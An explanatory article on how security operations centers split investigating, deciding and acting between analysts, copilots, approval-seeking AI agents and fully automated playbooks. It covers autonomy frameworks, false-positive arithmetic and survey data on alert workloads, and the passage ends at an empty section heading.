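# Manual, copilot, human-in-the-loop and fully automated security operations: who investigates, decides and acts

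## What does a security operations center do?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds when it finds one. It works from alerts, which are automatic notices that something on a system may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to have a harmless cause, and SOC staff spend much of their day finding out which ones don't. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a sponsored survey of 444 practitioners by the security training organization SANS, close to 100% of respondents said their SOC does this sorting.

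Traditionally, software collected the data and carried out commands, while people did the interpreting. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do some or all of the interpreting, and organizations differ in how much they hand over. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on which tasks they hand over, so it helps to follow a single alert from start to finish.

### One alert, from sensor to closure

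In an invented case, at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, someone in a company's accounts department opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. The attachment starts a scripting tool, which contacts a foreign server that no machine in the company has contacted before.

Detection comes first. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, where an "endpoint" is a device such as a laptop, phone or server. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memo on adopting EDR across US federal agencies, describes EDR as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis. One of the software's rules covers documents that start scripting tools. The laptop's behavior matches this rule, so the software sends an alert.

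The alert appears in the SIEM (security information and event management), the SOC's system for searching logs. Logs are the running records that computers keep of logins, connections, file changes and other activity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as software that gathers logs from across a network into one place and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity. It raises alerts automatically when something looks wrong, and analysts also search it directly. One query can list every machine that has contacted the foreign server this month. Without a SIEM, someone would have to log in to each machine to check.

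The next step is triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to pursue. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, covers this step and those that follow. It separates an *event*, which is anything observable that happens on a computer (a login, a software update), from an *incident*, which actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks the law or the organization's security rules. Triage is a quick check on whether an event looks like an incident and, if so, how severe and urgent it is. The guidance advises against handling incidents in order of arrival, because no SOC has the staff for that.

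Our alert passes triage, so an analyst investigates. The analyst checks what the script downloaded, whether the employee was expecting an invoice, and whether the employee's account has logged in anywhere unusual since. The analyst tries to reconstruct the sequence of events, find the root cause, and look for the same signs on other machines. Nelson and colleagues warn that if the analyst skips this search or does it incompletely, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed.

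If the script fetched a tool for stealing passwords, the analyst judges it malicious. Someone then contains the attack by cutting the laptop off from the network and disabling the account. Some teams delay containment and steer the intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off decoy environment, to gather more evidence. Nelson and colleagues call this delay potentially dangerous and want the legal department consulted beforehand. After containment, the responders remove whatever the intruder left behind and close the hole the intruder used. Recovery means restoring the machine from a clean backup or rebuilding it, changing passwords, and checking that everything works. The team closes the case with an after-action report.

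If the verdict had been "benign", the case would have ended hours or weeks earlier with a short note. In 2012, when NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues now say recovery often takes weeks or months.

### Playbooks and agents

Some of those steps need no person at the keyboard. SOAR software (security orchestration, automation and response) runs *playbooks*, which are fixed sequences of steps that people write in advance and that start when an alert meets set conditions. A playbook for the case above might read: if a document starts a scripting tool, and the tool contacts an address on the list of known malicious servers, then isolate the machine, disable the account, open a ticket and page the analyst on call. (The word has a second sense, a written checklist for people to follow, and that is how NIST uses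 it.)

A playbook handles only the cases its author foresaw. If the foreign server is too new to be on any list, the condition isn't met and the laptop stays online. Because its rules are fixed, a playbook is easy to read, test and debate before anyone switches it on. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR system can mistake ordinary behavior for an incident and isolate the machines involved, disrupting the services that depend on them.

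An analyst can paste the script into a language model and ask what it does, and the model on its own will explain it and stop. An *agent* is a language model that engineers have put in a loop with tools. The model picks a next step, such as a SIEM query, and software runs the query and returns the result. The model then uses the result to pick another step, and the loop continues until it reaches a conclusion. When investigating our laptop, an agent might look up the sender of the invoice, find that three colleagues received the same email, and check their laptops too, even though no procedure includes that step. It might also investigate an irrelevant login, and a second run on the same alert might take a different path.

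In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) rank AI systems by autonomy on a scale from 0 to 4. A level 2 system uses tools but follows preset logic, while a level 3 system plans, acts and reviews its own progress with little oversight. This is roughly the difference between a playbook and an agent. They rate the security risk as moderate below level 3 and high from level 3 up, because they consider more autonomous behavior harder to predict and audit.

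How a system chooses its steps is separate from what it has permission to do, so playbooks and agents don't fall on a single scale of increasing power. A simple playbook with no AI can take a server offline without asking anyone, while a sophisticated agent may only have permission to read logs.

### Investigating, deciding and acting

So it pays to split the SOC's work by function.

*Investigating* means choosing which evidence to look at and reading it. *Deciding* means reaching a verdict and then choosing a response. *Acting* means changing a live system, for example by isolating a laptop, disabling an account or restoring a backup.

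Different parties can investigate, decide and act in a single case. *The agentic SOC*, a blog post from Microsoft, which sells these tools, gives the example of an attempted credential theft. Built-in software acts within seconds, locking the account and isolating the device. Meanwhile, an AI agent investigates by searching email, cloud and login records for related activity and assembling the evidence. A human analyst then reviews the case and decides whether it belongs to a wider campaign and what the company should harden.

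A person makes most of the decisions during the case, but the software locked the account before anyone in the SOC had looked at the case. People had decided on the lock earlier, for a whole class of cases, when they set the conditions under which the software locks accounts. Playbooks generally work this way. People make the decision when they write the rule, so it helps to involve the right people at that stage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list includes security staff to pick which responses to automate, engineers to design the automation, developers who know how it will affect in-house software, and lawyers or compliance experts.

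Deciding also has two parts, judging whether activity is malicious and choosing the response, and different people can be responsible for each. The right response to a "malicious" verdict depends on whether it concerns a junior accountant's laptop or the server that processes every customer payment. An analyst may be free to isolate the laptop immediately, but Nelson and colleagues note that an organization's leadership may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service. When a vendor advertises that its AI "handles" an alert, the claim could cover any of these tasks, so it's worth asking which.

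### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a harmless event judged "malicious", and a *false negative* is an attack judged "benign". In a made-up example, a SOC gives verdicts on 1,000 alerts, 20 of which come from real attacks.

| | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless event | 24 (false positives) | 956 | 980 |
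| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of malicious verdicts that are right, here 16 of 40, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of real attacks that the SOC finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Raising one tends to lower the other. An analyst who calls anything slightly odd malicious will miss fewer attacks but lock out more innocent employees.

The SOC in the table classified 972 of 1,000 alerts correctly, an accuracy of 97.2%. Someone who closed all 1,000 as benign without reading them would score higher, at 98%. Readers can therefore learn very little from a security tool's accuracy unless its precision and recall are also reported.

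Real attacks are often far rarer than 20 in 1,000. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At the table's error rates, a SOC that received a million such alerts would find 80 of the 100 attacks, but it would also wrongly flag 2.4% of the harmless alerts, producing about 24,500 false positives. Roughly one malicious verdict in 300 would be right. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and analysts can't solve it by being more diligent. The 0.01% figure comes from a single SOC, and others will differ, but even if attacks were ten times as common, only about one malicious verdict in 30 would be right.

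People in the field also use "false positive" for any *alert* with a harmless cause, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre does. By that definition the table contains 980 false positives, not 24, so a vendor's promise to cut false positives by 90% could refer to either count. Recall in the table covers only attacks that set off an alert, so it leaves out intruders who trigger no rule. Some alerts also never get a verdict. Ndichu and colleagues track these separately, as the uninvestigated rate, and treat a high rate as a sign of *alert fatigue*, in which a flood of mostly harmless alerts leads analysts to miss real ones or reach them late.

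### Tiers and hired help

Larger SOCs usually arrange their analysts in tiers. In the scheme that Ndichu and colleagues describe, tier 1 does triage, and tier 2 investigates incidents and escalates where necessary. Tier 3 does forensics and *threat hunting*, the search for intruders that alerts have missed. Engineers maintain the tools. Microsoft expects AI to take over triage and basic investigation, which would cover most of tier 1's job and some of tier 2's.

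Many organizations have nothing this elaborate. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American nonprofit research company MITRE, describes arrangements ranging from small businesses with no standing capability, through organizations where security is one of an employee's several duties, to central teams and hierarchies of SOCs. It also lists managed providers, which are companies that run SOC services for other organizations for a fee.

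Even organizations with their own SOC commonly hire a provider. Monitoring is tedious to staff at night, and Crowley finds that organizations often use an outside firm to cover off-hours or to do first-line triage and escalate to internal staff. Because a provider sees many customers at once, it may recognize an attack on one from what it saw at another. However, David S notes in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that outside analysts may not know how a system is built and may respond more slowly than internal ones. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that providers easily spot activity that would be abnormal anywhere but can miss subtler signs if they don't know the network.

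NIST advises organizations to specify the division of labor in the contract, including whether the provider may switch off a service to contain an attack or must ask first. SOCs were therefore debating how much to delegate, and to whom, well before AI agents existed. An agent raises much the same concern as a contractor who knows a lot about attacks in general but very little about the company.

### Four ways to divide the work

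With the functions separated, the four models come down to who holds each one.

- In the manual model, people investigate, decide and act, using tools that only collect data, display it and carry out commands.
- In the copilot model, AI answers an analyst's questions or drafts work, while the analyst directs the investigation, decides and acts.
- In the human-in-the-loop agentic model, an AI agent investigates and proposes a verdict or an action, and a person must approve it before it takes effect.
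- In the fully automated model, software investigates, decides and acts without a person's approval in the individual case.

The fully automated model includes plain playbooks as well as agents, so a company that has never bought an AI product may already handle some of its alerts this way.

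## Who investigates, decides and acts in each model?

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to an accountant's email account at 2 a.m. on a weeknight, from a country with no previous sign-ins. A few minutes later, they create a rule that forwards a copy of every incoming message to an outside address. This combination is a well-known sign of a stolen account, because forwarding lets a thief keep reading the mail even after the owner changes the password. But the accountant may be traveling and want his mail on a personal account.

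At sign-in, the mail service opened a session by giving the browser a token that keeps it logged in. Revoking the session cancels the token and immediately logs out whoever is using it. A real traveler then has to log in again, which is a minor annoyance. A thief who knows the password can log in again too, so responders normally also reset the password and delete the forwarding rule.

### The same night in four SOCs

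In a manual SOC, the alert goes into a queue. If an analyst is on shift, she chooses what to look up, using each result to decide what to check next. She might start with the account's past sign-ins, then check the address that receives the forwarded mail and any other accounts that the same foreign machine has tried. She concludes that someone has stolen the account and revokes the session herself in the identity system. The systems log her searches and the revocation under her name, but her reasons are recorded only if she types them into the ticket. If nobody is on shift, the alert waits until morning while the account continues to forward mail.

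A copilot changes how the analyst works more than it changes who is in charge. She asks in plain English for the account's sign-ins over the past ninety days, and the model writes the query and summarizes the result. It may suggest checking the forwarding address next, but she decides whether to. The chat history improves the record by preserving her questions in order. If she's asleep, the copilot does nothing because nobody has asked it anything. Even if the company sets it up to summarize each alert on arrival, the account's session stays open all night.

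In the human-in-the-loop agentic model, the alert itself starts the agent, which pulls the sign-in history, looks up the forwarding address, and searches for a travel booking but finds none. By 2:10 it has proposed a verdict of "malicious" and sent the on-call analyst a request to revoke the session. Her approval settles the verdict and authorizes the revocation, which software carries out. But she is judging a case that the agent assembled, so if it had not looked for a travel booking, she would have had to notice the gap herself.

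This model can leave a much fuller record than the first two. In a 2026 white paper, Microsoft calls for an unalterable log entry for each agent action, recording the decision, the data behind it, the agent's confidence and whether a person reviewed it. A logged approval shows that someone approved the action but gives little indication of how carefully she reviewed it. If she sleeps through the request, the investigation will be finished when she wakes up, but the session will still be open.

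In the fully automated model, software revokes the session without sending anyone a request. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product for almost exactly this situation. The security company Blackpoint designed the agent to contain "high-confidence" identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, and put it on general sale in July 2026. A plain playbook could also do the job. Its author might have written a rule to revoke an account's sessions if the account signs in from a new country and sets up outside forwarding within ten minutes. The author would have chosen all the queries when writing the playbook months ago, so nobody would need to choose the next one at 2 a.m.

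The record then shows which conditions the case met or which steps the agent took, but it doesn't name an approver for this case. The closest thing to an approver is the person who turned the rule on. If the accountant really was traveling, the SOC may first learn of the mistake when he calls to complain.

A company can also put a person *on the loop*, meaning software acts unless a supervisor steps in. This is a supervised form of full automation, and it has its own row here because what happens overnight depends on whether the supervisor is awake.

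| Model | Who picks the next query | Who fixes the verdict | Who revokes the session | What record remains | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | System logs and the analyst's notes | The alert waits and the session stays open |
| Copilot | Analyst, with suggestions | Analyst | Analyst | The same, plus the chat history | The session stays open |
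| Human-in-the-loop agentic | Agent | Analyst, on the agent's proposal | Software, after approval | The agent's steps and the approver's name | The investigation is finished but the session stays open |
| Fully automated, person on the loop | Agent or playbook author | Software, unless a person objects | Software, after a chance to object | Steps taken and any objection | Software revokes the session |
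| Fully automated, no supervisor | Agent or playbook author | Software | Software, at once | Steps taken or conditions met | Software has already revoked the session |

### When nobody answers

A system with a human *in the loop* acts only if the analyst approves, while one with a human *on the loop* acts unless she stops it. The messages she gets on her phone can look almost identical: "Revoke this session?" in the first case and "Revoking this session in five minutes. Stop?" in the second. If she is awake and paying attention, she can produce the same result with either. If she's asleep, the session stays open in the first case and is closed in the second.

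Choosing between a person in the loop and a person on the loop is partly a choice about which mistake to make at night. Suppose that software flags thirty sign-ins as possible account thefts over a few months, always while the on-call analyst is asleep, and that only one is a theft. With a person in the loop, the company disturbs no traveling employees but leaves the thief in the mailbox until morning, whereas with a person on the loop, it logs out the thief and twenty-nine employees. Many companies would accept the second outcome for a session that takes a minute to restore, but it would be reckless to accept as many mistakes with the server that processes customer payments.

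A single setting can turn a human-in-the-loop product into a fully automated one. If an approval request expires after ten minutes and the software then acts anyway, the product doesn't really keep a person in the loop, even if the vendor says it does. Similarly, a system that gives a supervisor five minutes to object is fully automated with a five-minute delay if no one is there to review the action. Buyers can learn a lot about which model a product uses by asking what happens when a request times out.

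### Levels of automation

Engineers described arrangements between full manual control and full automation long before SOCs existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT set out a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines.

In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 up the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterward at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports at level 9 only when its program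 calls for it. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

The two phone messages are levels 5 and 6, which are adjacent on the scale. The machine doesn't have to be more intelligent at level 6 than at level 5.

The 2000 paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, also made the scale much more useful by pointing out that one number can't describe a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

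- *Information acquisition* is gathering the data, such as the sign-in logs.
- *Information analysis* is working out what the data mean.
- *Decision selection* is choosing among possible responses.
- *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice.

Acquisition and analysis roughly make up investigating, selection matches deciding, and implementation matches acting. The fit is looser for deciding, which includes both the verdict and the choice of response. The verdict arguably belongs under analysis, since "someone has stolen this account" is a claim about the world, and only the choice of response belongs under selection. Software can be excellent at verdicts and still choose a bad response, for instance because it has no record that the accountant is closing the year's books that night.

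Rating each function separately makes the contrast between agents and playbooks more precise. The approval-seeking agent in the 2 a.m. case is highly automated in acquisition and analysis and is at level 5 for selection. The ten-minute playbook does hardly any analysis but is at level 7 or above for selection.

Parasuraman and his coauthors wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on people, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be. Losing skill at one stage can affect another, because an analyst who no longer gathers evidence may get worse at judging it. Microsoft concedes in its white paper that junior analysts learn the job by doing the repetitive work that AI does well.

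### Five levels for a SOC

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for security teams that runs from 0 to 4, inspired by the SAE scale for self-driving cars, which runs from 0 to 5. The security vendor Vectra AI, in its survey of the field, *Agentic SOC explained*, calls this the only scale worth adopting as an anchor and reports that *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* published the framework on July 30, 2026.

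| Level | What software does | Human role the framework assigns | Autonomy score | Closest of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Displays logs and alerts | People do everything | About 0 | Manual |
| 1, AI-assisted | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | In control | 0.2–0.4 | Copilot |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Prepares responses and waits for approval of critical ones | On the loop | 0.4–0.6 | Human-in-the-loop agentic |
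| 3, conditionally autonomous | Acts on defined tasks and escalates exceptions | On the loop | 0.7–0.8 | Fully automated, with a supervisor |
| 4, fully autonomous | Hunts, contains, restores and reports | Out of the loop, auditing afterward | 0.9–1.0 | Fully automated |

The ends of the table match well, but the middle doesn't. Mohsin and colleagues require a person to approve critical actions at level 2, which is the definition of *in* the loop, but they label the role *on* the loop. They then put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the title of level 3, where analysts only supervise and step in for exceptions. Vectra AI adds to the confusion by placing "in the loop" at levels 2 to 3 and "on the loop" close to level 4. When comparing two products, it is probably better to ignore these labels and read the descriptions.

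Level 2 also contains more than one model. In Mohsin and colleagues' example, a SOAR platform starts isolating a machine as soon as it detects malware, but waits for a person before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. An ordinary accountant's account isn't privileged, so on a natural reading a level 2 SOC might revoke the 2 a.m. session without approval and still count as "AI acts with human approval". Mohsin and colleagues also let software dismiss false positives at levels 2 and 3 without a person approving the verdict.

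The framework's level 1 is also a poor fit for the copilot model, because its example is a SIEM that scores alerts by severity, which many teams would regard as an ordinary feature of a manual SOC. The framework describes level 3 in terms of "advanced AI agents", but a ten-line playbook with permission to disable accounts has the same authority to act.

Behind the levels is a formula for how much autonomy, A, a task should get:

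A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights, also between 0 and 1. Human involvement is 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty.

The formula reflects the sensible intuition that people should keep control of hard and risky tasks and give it up as a system earns trust, but some values produce strange results. With both weights and trust at one half, revoking the accountant's session (complexity 0.2, risk 0.4) gets an autonomy score of 0.85, which falls in the gap between levels 3 and 4. Shutting down the payment server (complexity and risk both 1) gets 0.5, so a person would have to approve it, which seems about right. But if trust rises to 1, the second term becomes zero and both tasks get full autonomy, however much damage a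 mistake could do. With both weights at 1, no trust, and maximum risk and complexity, the formula gives −1 on a scale that starts at 0.

The trust thresholds are similarly rough, with one word per task: "high" for blocking a known malicious address, "medium" for sorting phishing emails with human review, and "low" for investigating a previously unknown software flaw. Mohsin and colleagues define these as the trust required before a team can safely delegate the task. By that definition, the hardest task on the list would need the least trust, so "low" presumably means that nobody trusts AI with that task yet. A SOC manager could use the framework to start a useful discussion about which tasks to delegate, but couldn't use it to calculate the answer.

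### One team, several models

A more basic problem is that 1 − A treats human control as a single quantity, but a SOC can divide that control in ways that don't fit any ordered set of levels.

One way is to contain first and investigate later. Software revokes the session at 2:05, and at 8 a.m. an analyst checks the logs, decides whether it was a theft and restores access if it wasn't. The action is fully automated, while the investigation may be entirely manual. A ladder of automation levels puts independent action near the top, after software has proved reliable at easier tasks. Here the software does almost no analysis, and the company lets it act because the action is easy to undo.

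Mohsin and colleagues saw something similar when they tested an AI assistant called CyberAlly in war games on a simulated port, with four attackers and ten defenders in each exercise. The assistant normally needed approval for major actions, but analysts gave it more autonomy as they came to trust it. When attackers sent abnormal commands to the port's driverless train, CyberAlly alerted the engineers and isolated the affected controllers, then suggested inspecting the whole system. Analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks it should not have made. By the end, the team was running the assistant at three levels of autonomy, depending on the task.

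Another arrangement lets software close the alerts it judges benign while people handle the rest. Microsoft says its phishing agent dismisses harmless messages that employees have reported and escalates credible threats. Such software has a great deal of power to decide, even though it never touches a live system, because nobody looks again at the alerts it closes. If an agent finds a calendar entry saying "Lisbon" and closes the 2 a.m. alert, the thief stays in the mailbox and no analyst sees the case.

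A team can also divide the work by action. Microsoft proposes three tiers, in which agents add context to alerts by themselves, people approve medium-risk steps such as isolating an account, and people carry out high-risk decisions such as declaring a breach. A single incident could pass through all three. Microsoft doesn't place actions consistently, though. Its blog post on the agentic SOC describes built-in software locking an account within seconds, while its white paper lists isolating an account among the steps that need approval. The two may refer to attacks detected with different degrees of certainty, in which case the tier depends on the evidence as well as the action.

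*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) builds the sorting into its design for a more autonomous SOC, and its worked example closely resembles the 2 a.m. case. Someone phishes a finance analyst's password, logs in to a company workstation and moves toward a database server that the analyst has never used. A language model proposes three explanations and gives each a confidence score: stolen credentials (0.74), abuse of login tickets (0.52) and a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). A second component checks each explanation against a map of the network and rejects the harmless one because the map shows no scheduled task or service under the analyst's name.

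The system then ranks possible responses by taking 0.7 times how well each would contain the attack and subtracting 0.3 times the harm to the business. Isolating the workstation scores 0.599 and disabling the account scores 0.498. Low-impact plans run automatically, and high-impact plans go to an analyst. So the same system can be fully automated for one response and human-in-the-loop for another.

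The example also shows how much the system depends on the company's records. It rejected the innocent explanation because nothing in the map supported it, and it would have done the same if the cause had been a forgotten script that nobody had documented. Roy and Singh tested their prototype on 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an artificial network of 50 machines. The test showed that the steps work together, but not how often the answer is right. Their top-ranked response wouldn't be available in the 2 a.m. case, because the thief is using a computer that the company doesn't own.

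For these reasons, the four models describe how a team handles a class of alert better than they describe the team as a whole. A company might reasonably use the manual model for suspected insider theft, the fully automated model for known malware, and the human-in-the-loop model for everything that involves the finance department.

### Assistants, agents and the "autonomous SOC"

According to Vectra AI, the research firm Gartner divides these products into two broader categories: *Cybersecurity AI Assistants*, which only help a person, and *AI SOC Agents*, which act autonomously. Vectra AI matches assistants to level 1 of the five-level framework and agents to levels 2 to 4. Separating copilots from everything above them is useful because Gartner warns repeatedly about "agent washing", the practice of selling an assistant as an agent. But two products in the agent category could still differ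 in whether they need permission to revoke a session.

Vectra AI counts six analyst firms using five labels, including "agentic SOC", "AI-driven SOC" and "autonomous SOC", which GigaOm uses. The last label has led to a long argument over whether autonomous SOCs exist.

In Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* (October 2022), the analyst Allie Mellen took "autonomous" to mean working without direct human control and rejected the idea outright. She argued that automation suits simple processes with predictable inputs, but attackers supply unpredictable ones. Each step that a team adds to an automated playbook narrows the cases it fits, and she thought that most teams struggled to get much value from more than five or ten playbooks. Even routine jobs can go wrong without a check, as when software that removes departed employees' access removes the chief executive's. She also argued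 that people can always outwit machines, and that chess programs win because their opponents, unlike attackers, obey the rules.

ChatGPT came out a month later, and parts of the argument are now weaker. An agent that chooses its own queries isn't bound to a fixed sequence of steps, so the objections to rigid playbooks mostly don't apply to it. Mellen's claim that technology would never match human ingenuity also seems much less convincing than it did. The point about opponents holds up better, since a thief who learns which sign-ins trigger the software can try to avoid them, and can also attack the agent itself.

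Mellen's position has changed. In Tines' *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?*, a set of answers that followed a webinar in February 2025, she accepted that AI could triage alerts and gather evidence, but said that an analyst must validate everything it does because the analyst is responsible for the result. That would permit the first three models and rule out full automation, at least when AI makes the decisions. By November 2025, according to *Meet the Challenge of the New AI Frontier* (2025), a vendor's blog post about a Forrester conference, she was telling the audience that AI would change everything in security within a decade. She described agents that make decisions without constant human intervention, and warned of considerable risk.

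Vectra AI reports that in August 2026 she was advising buyers to examine accuracy, repeatability and explanations, on the grounds that it's hard to trust a technology that doesn't always give the same answer. This nearly reverses the 2022 argument, which was that playbooks were too rigid to cope with a SOC's messy inputs. The objection to agents is that they are too variable, a problem playbooks don't have because they do the same thing every time.

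Others still hold that a SOC needs people. In *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he labels a rant, Chuvakin calls people delusional if they expect a SOC with no humans anywhere. Expel's *AI SOC vs. autonomous SOC vs. AI-augmented SOC*, updated in November 2026, says that no vendor runs an autonomous SOC in production "in any meaningful sense". Expel, which sells a managed service with human analysts, argues that attackers can study an automated defense and evade it, that software often lacks the business context to distinguish unusual activity from malicious activity, and that regulators expect a person to answer for serious decisions. It adds that if no one is watching, a systematic error can persist until a breach exposes it.

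In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) wants to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. Splunk, which sells software for autonomous SOCs, says in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* that the autonomous SOC is "no longer theoretical".

Much of this disagreement is about what "autonomous SOC" means. Splunk's "trusted autonomous SOC" still includes human oversight, which Splunk calls essential. Expel says AI can handle low-risk containment, with people handling novel attacks and high-impact decisions. Both companies would let software act alone in some cases and would keep people on the security team. Nobody in the dispute has pointed to an autonomous SOC with no people. But if the term means that software investigates, decides and acts on certain alerts without anyone approving each case, playbooks have done a simple version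 of this for years, and Blackpoint now sells an AI version.

The main disagreement is over how far that automated part can grow. Vectra AI quotes engineers from a large online platform who told the 2026 Black Hat security conference that they had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy" for a design that keeps their agents within set bounds.

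## How many alerts can each model handle, and how fast?

Alerts can arrive faster than a SOC's analysts can investigate them, and an intruder can finish an attack before anyone responds. A model that solves the first problem doesn't necessarily solve the second.

### The measured load

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarizes a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. ViB conducted the survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs. The median organization receives about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones pull the mean up to nearly 1,000. An alert waits a median of 23 minutes for an analyst to pick it up (mean 55), and a thorough investigation then takes a median of about 45 minutes (mean 75).

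On average, the organizations leave 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent of respondents said an alert they had neglected later turned out to threaten customer data, system uptime or the business. For 34%, this happened at least three times in a year.

The 60% is a share of respondents, though, so it is a poor measure of the risk of skipping any one alert. An organization that skips 28 alerts a day skips about 10,000 a year. If three of those turn out to matter, that is roughly one in 3,400, so a team could choose sensibly which alerts to skip and still be in the 60%. Alert volume probably also helps explain why 46% of organizations with more than 5,000 employees had three or more such misses, compared with 13% of the smallest.

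Alert counts also understate the load. Forty percent of respondents have turned off a detection rule, or say they might, because they don't have enough people to investigate its alerts.

Two other surveys give much higher figures for neglected alerts. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 practitioners and managers and reports that 63% of alerts go unaddressed. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert.

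Part of the gap may come from wording. An analyst who glances at an alert and closes it after ten seconds has arguably addressed it without investigating it. Respondents may also define "alert" differently, since some will count every notice from every tool and others only what is left after the SIEM groups duplicates.

Kohgadai's 28% is an average across organizations, so it could understate the share of all alerts that nobody investigates. Suppose one company gets 100 alerts a day and fails to investigate 10% of them, while another gets 10,000 and fails to investigate 60%. The average of the two rates is 35%, but almost 60% of all the alerts are never investigated.

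All three sponsors sell remedies for neglected alerts, so they benefit from alarming numbers. It seems safe to conclude that many SOCs leave a large share of alerts unread, but the exact share within the 28% to 63% range is uncertain. Reducing alerts may not be enough, since Vectra AI found that teams were still overwhelmed after alert volumes declined.

### A day's work in analyst hours

Multiplying the number of alerts by the minutes of human work per alert gives a rough idea of what each model demands.

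| Model | Analyst minutes per alert | Hours a day for 100 alerts | Hours a day for 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 45 | 75 | 750 |
| Copilot | 30 | 50 | 500 |
| Human-in-the-loop agentic | 5 | 8.3 | 83 |
| Fully automated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the 45 minutes comes directly from Kohgadai's survey. The copilot figure is a third lower, based on the average saving reported by AI users in the survey. That saving is their own estimate and covers all kinds of AI, not just copilots. The five minutes to review an agent's report is an illustrative assumption. The zero excludes the hours people spend building, tuning and auditing the automation.

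If analysts worked eight-hour shifts and did nothing else, the manual SOC would need between nine and ten on duty every day, including weekends. The copilot SOC would need just over six, and the human-in-the-loop SOC just over one. For comparison, 35% of the SOCs in Kohgadai's survey have fewer than ten full-time analysts in total.

With ten times as many alerts, the human-in-the-loop SOC needs 83 hours of review a day, more than the manual SOC needed for the original 100. The company can run more copies of the agent, but someone has to read every copy's reports. A better agent raises the team's capacity only if its reports are quicker to check. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the agent multiplies that capacity by three instead of nine. A one-minute review would multiply it by 45, but an analyst working that fast is probably approving reports without checking them.

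A thousand alerts a day is a realistic load, since 27% of Kohgadai's respondents already get 500 or more. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a much larger one. CrowdStrike sells security software and monitoring, and its threat-hunting team's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day across its customers. The team sends those customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly 100 a day. Spending five minutes on each lead would take over a million hours a day, so software has to discard nearly all of them before anyone looks. A lead is a weaker signal than an alert, but an ordinary SOC could also have software filter its alerts before analysts see them.

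For example, the SOC with 1,000 alerts could have people review only the 50 that the agent classifies as malicious or doubtful. That takes about four hours. The other 950 then fall under the fully automated model.

These totals are only illustrations, because multiplying medians doesn't give an exact total. If nine alerts take 5 minutes each and the tenth takes 5 hours, the median is 5 minutes. Multiplying that by ten gives 50 minutes, but the alerts take almost 6 hours. Using the 75-minute mean would raise the manual total from 75 hours to 125. That wouldn't be exact either, because the mean is across respondents, and SOCs with many alerts may spend less time on each.

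A larger problem is that almost no SOC investigates every alert thoroughly. Analysts close many at triage, and a team of five that receives 100 alerts a day couldn't function otherwise. The 75 hours is how long it would take to investigate them all thoroughly. An agent's main benefit may therefore be that it investigates alerts that analysts would otherwise skim or skip, and it may save the team far less than 67 hours of existing work.

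### How fast attackers move

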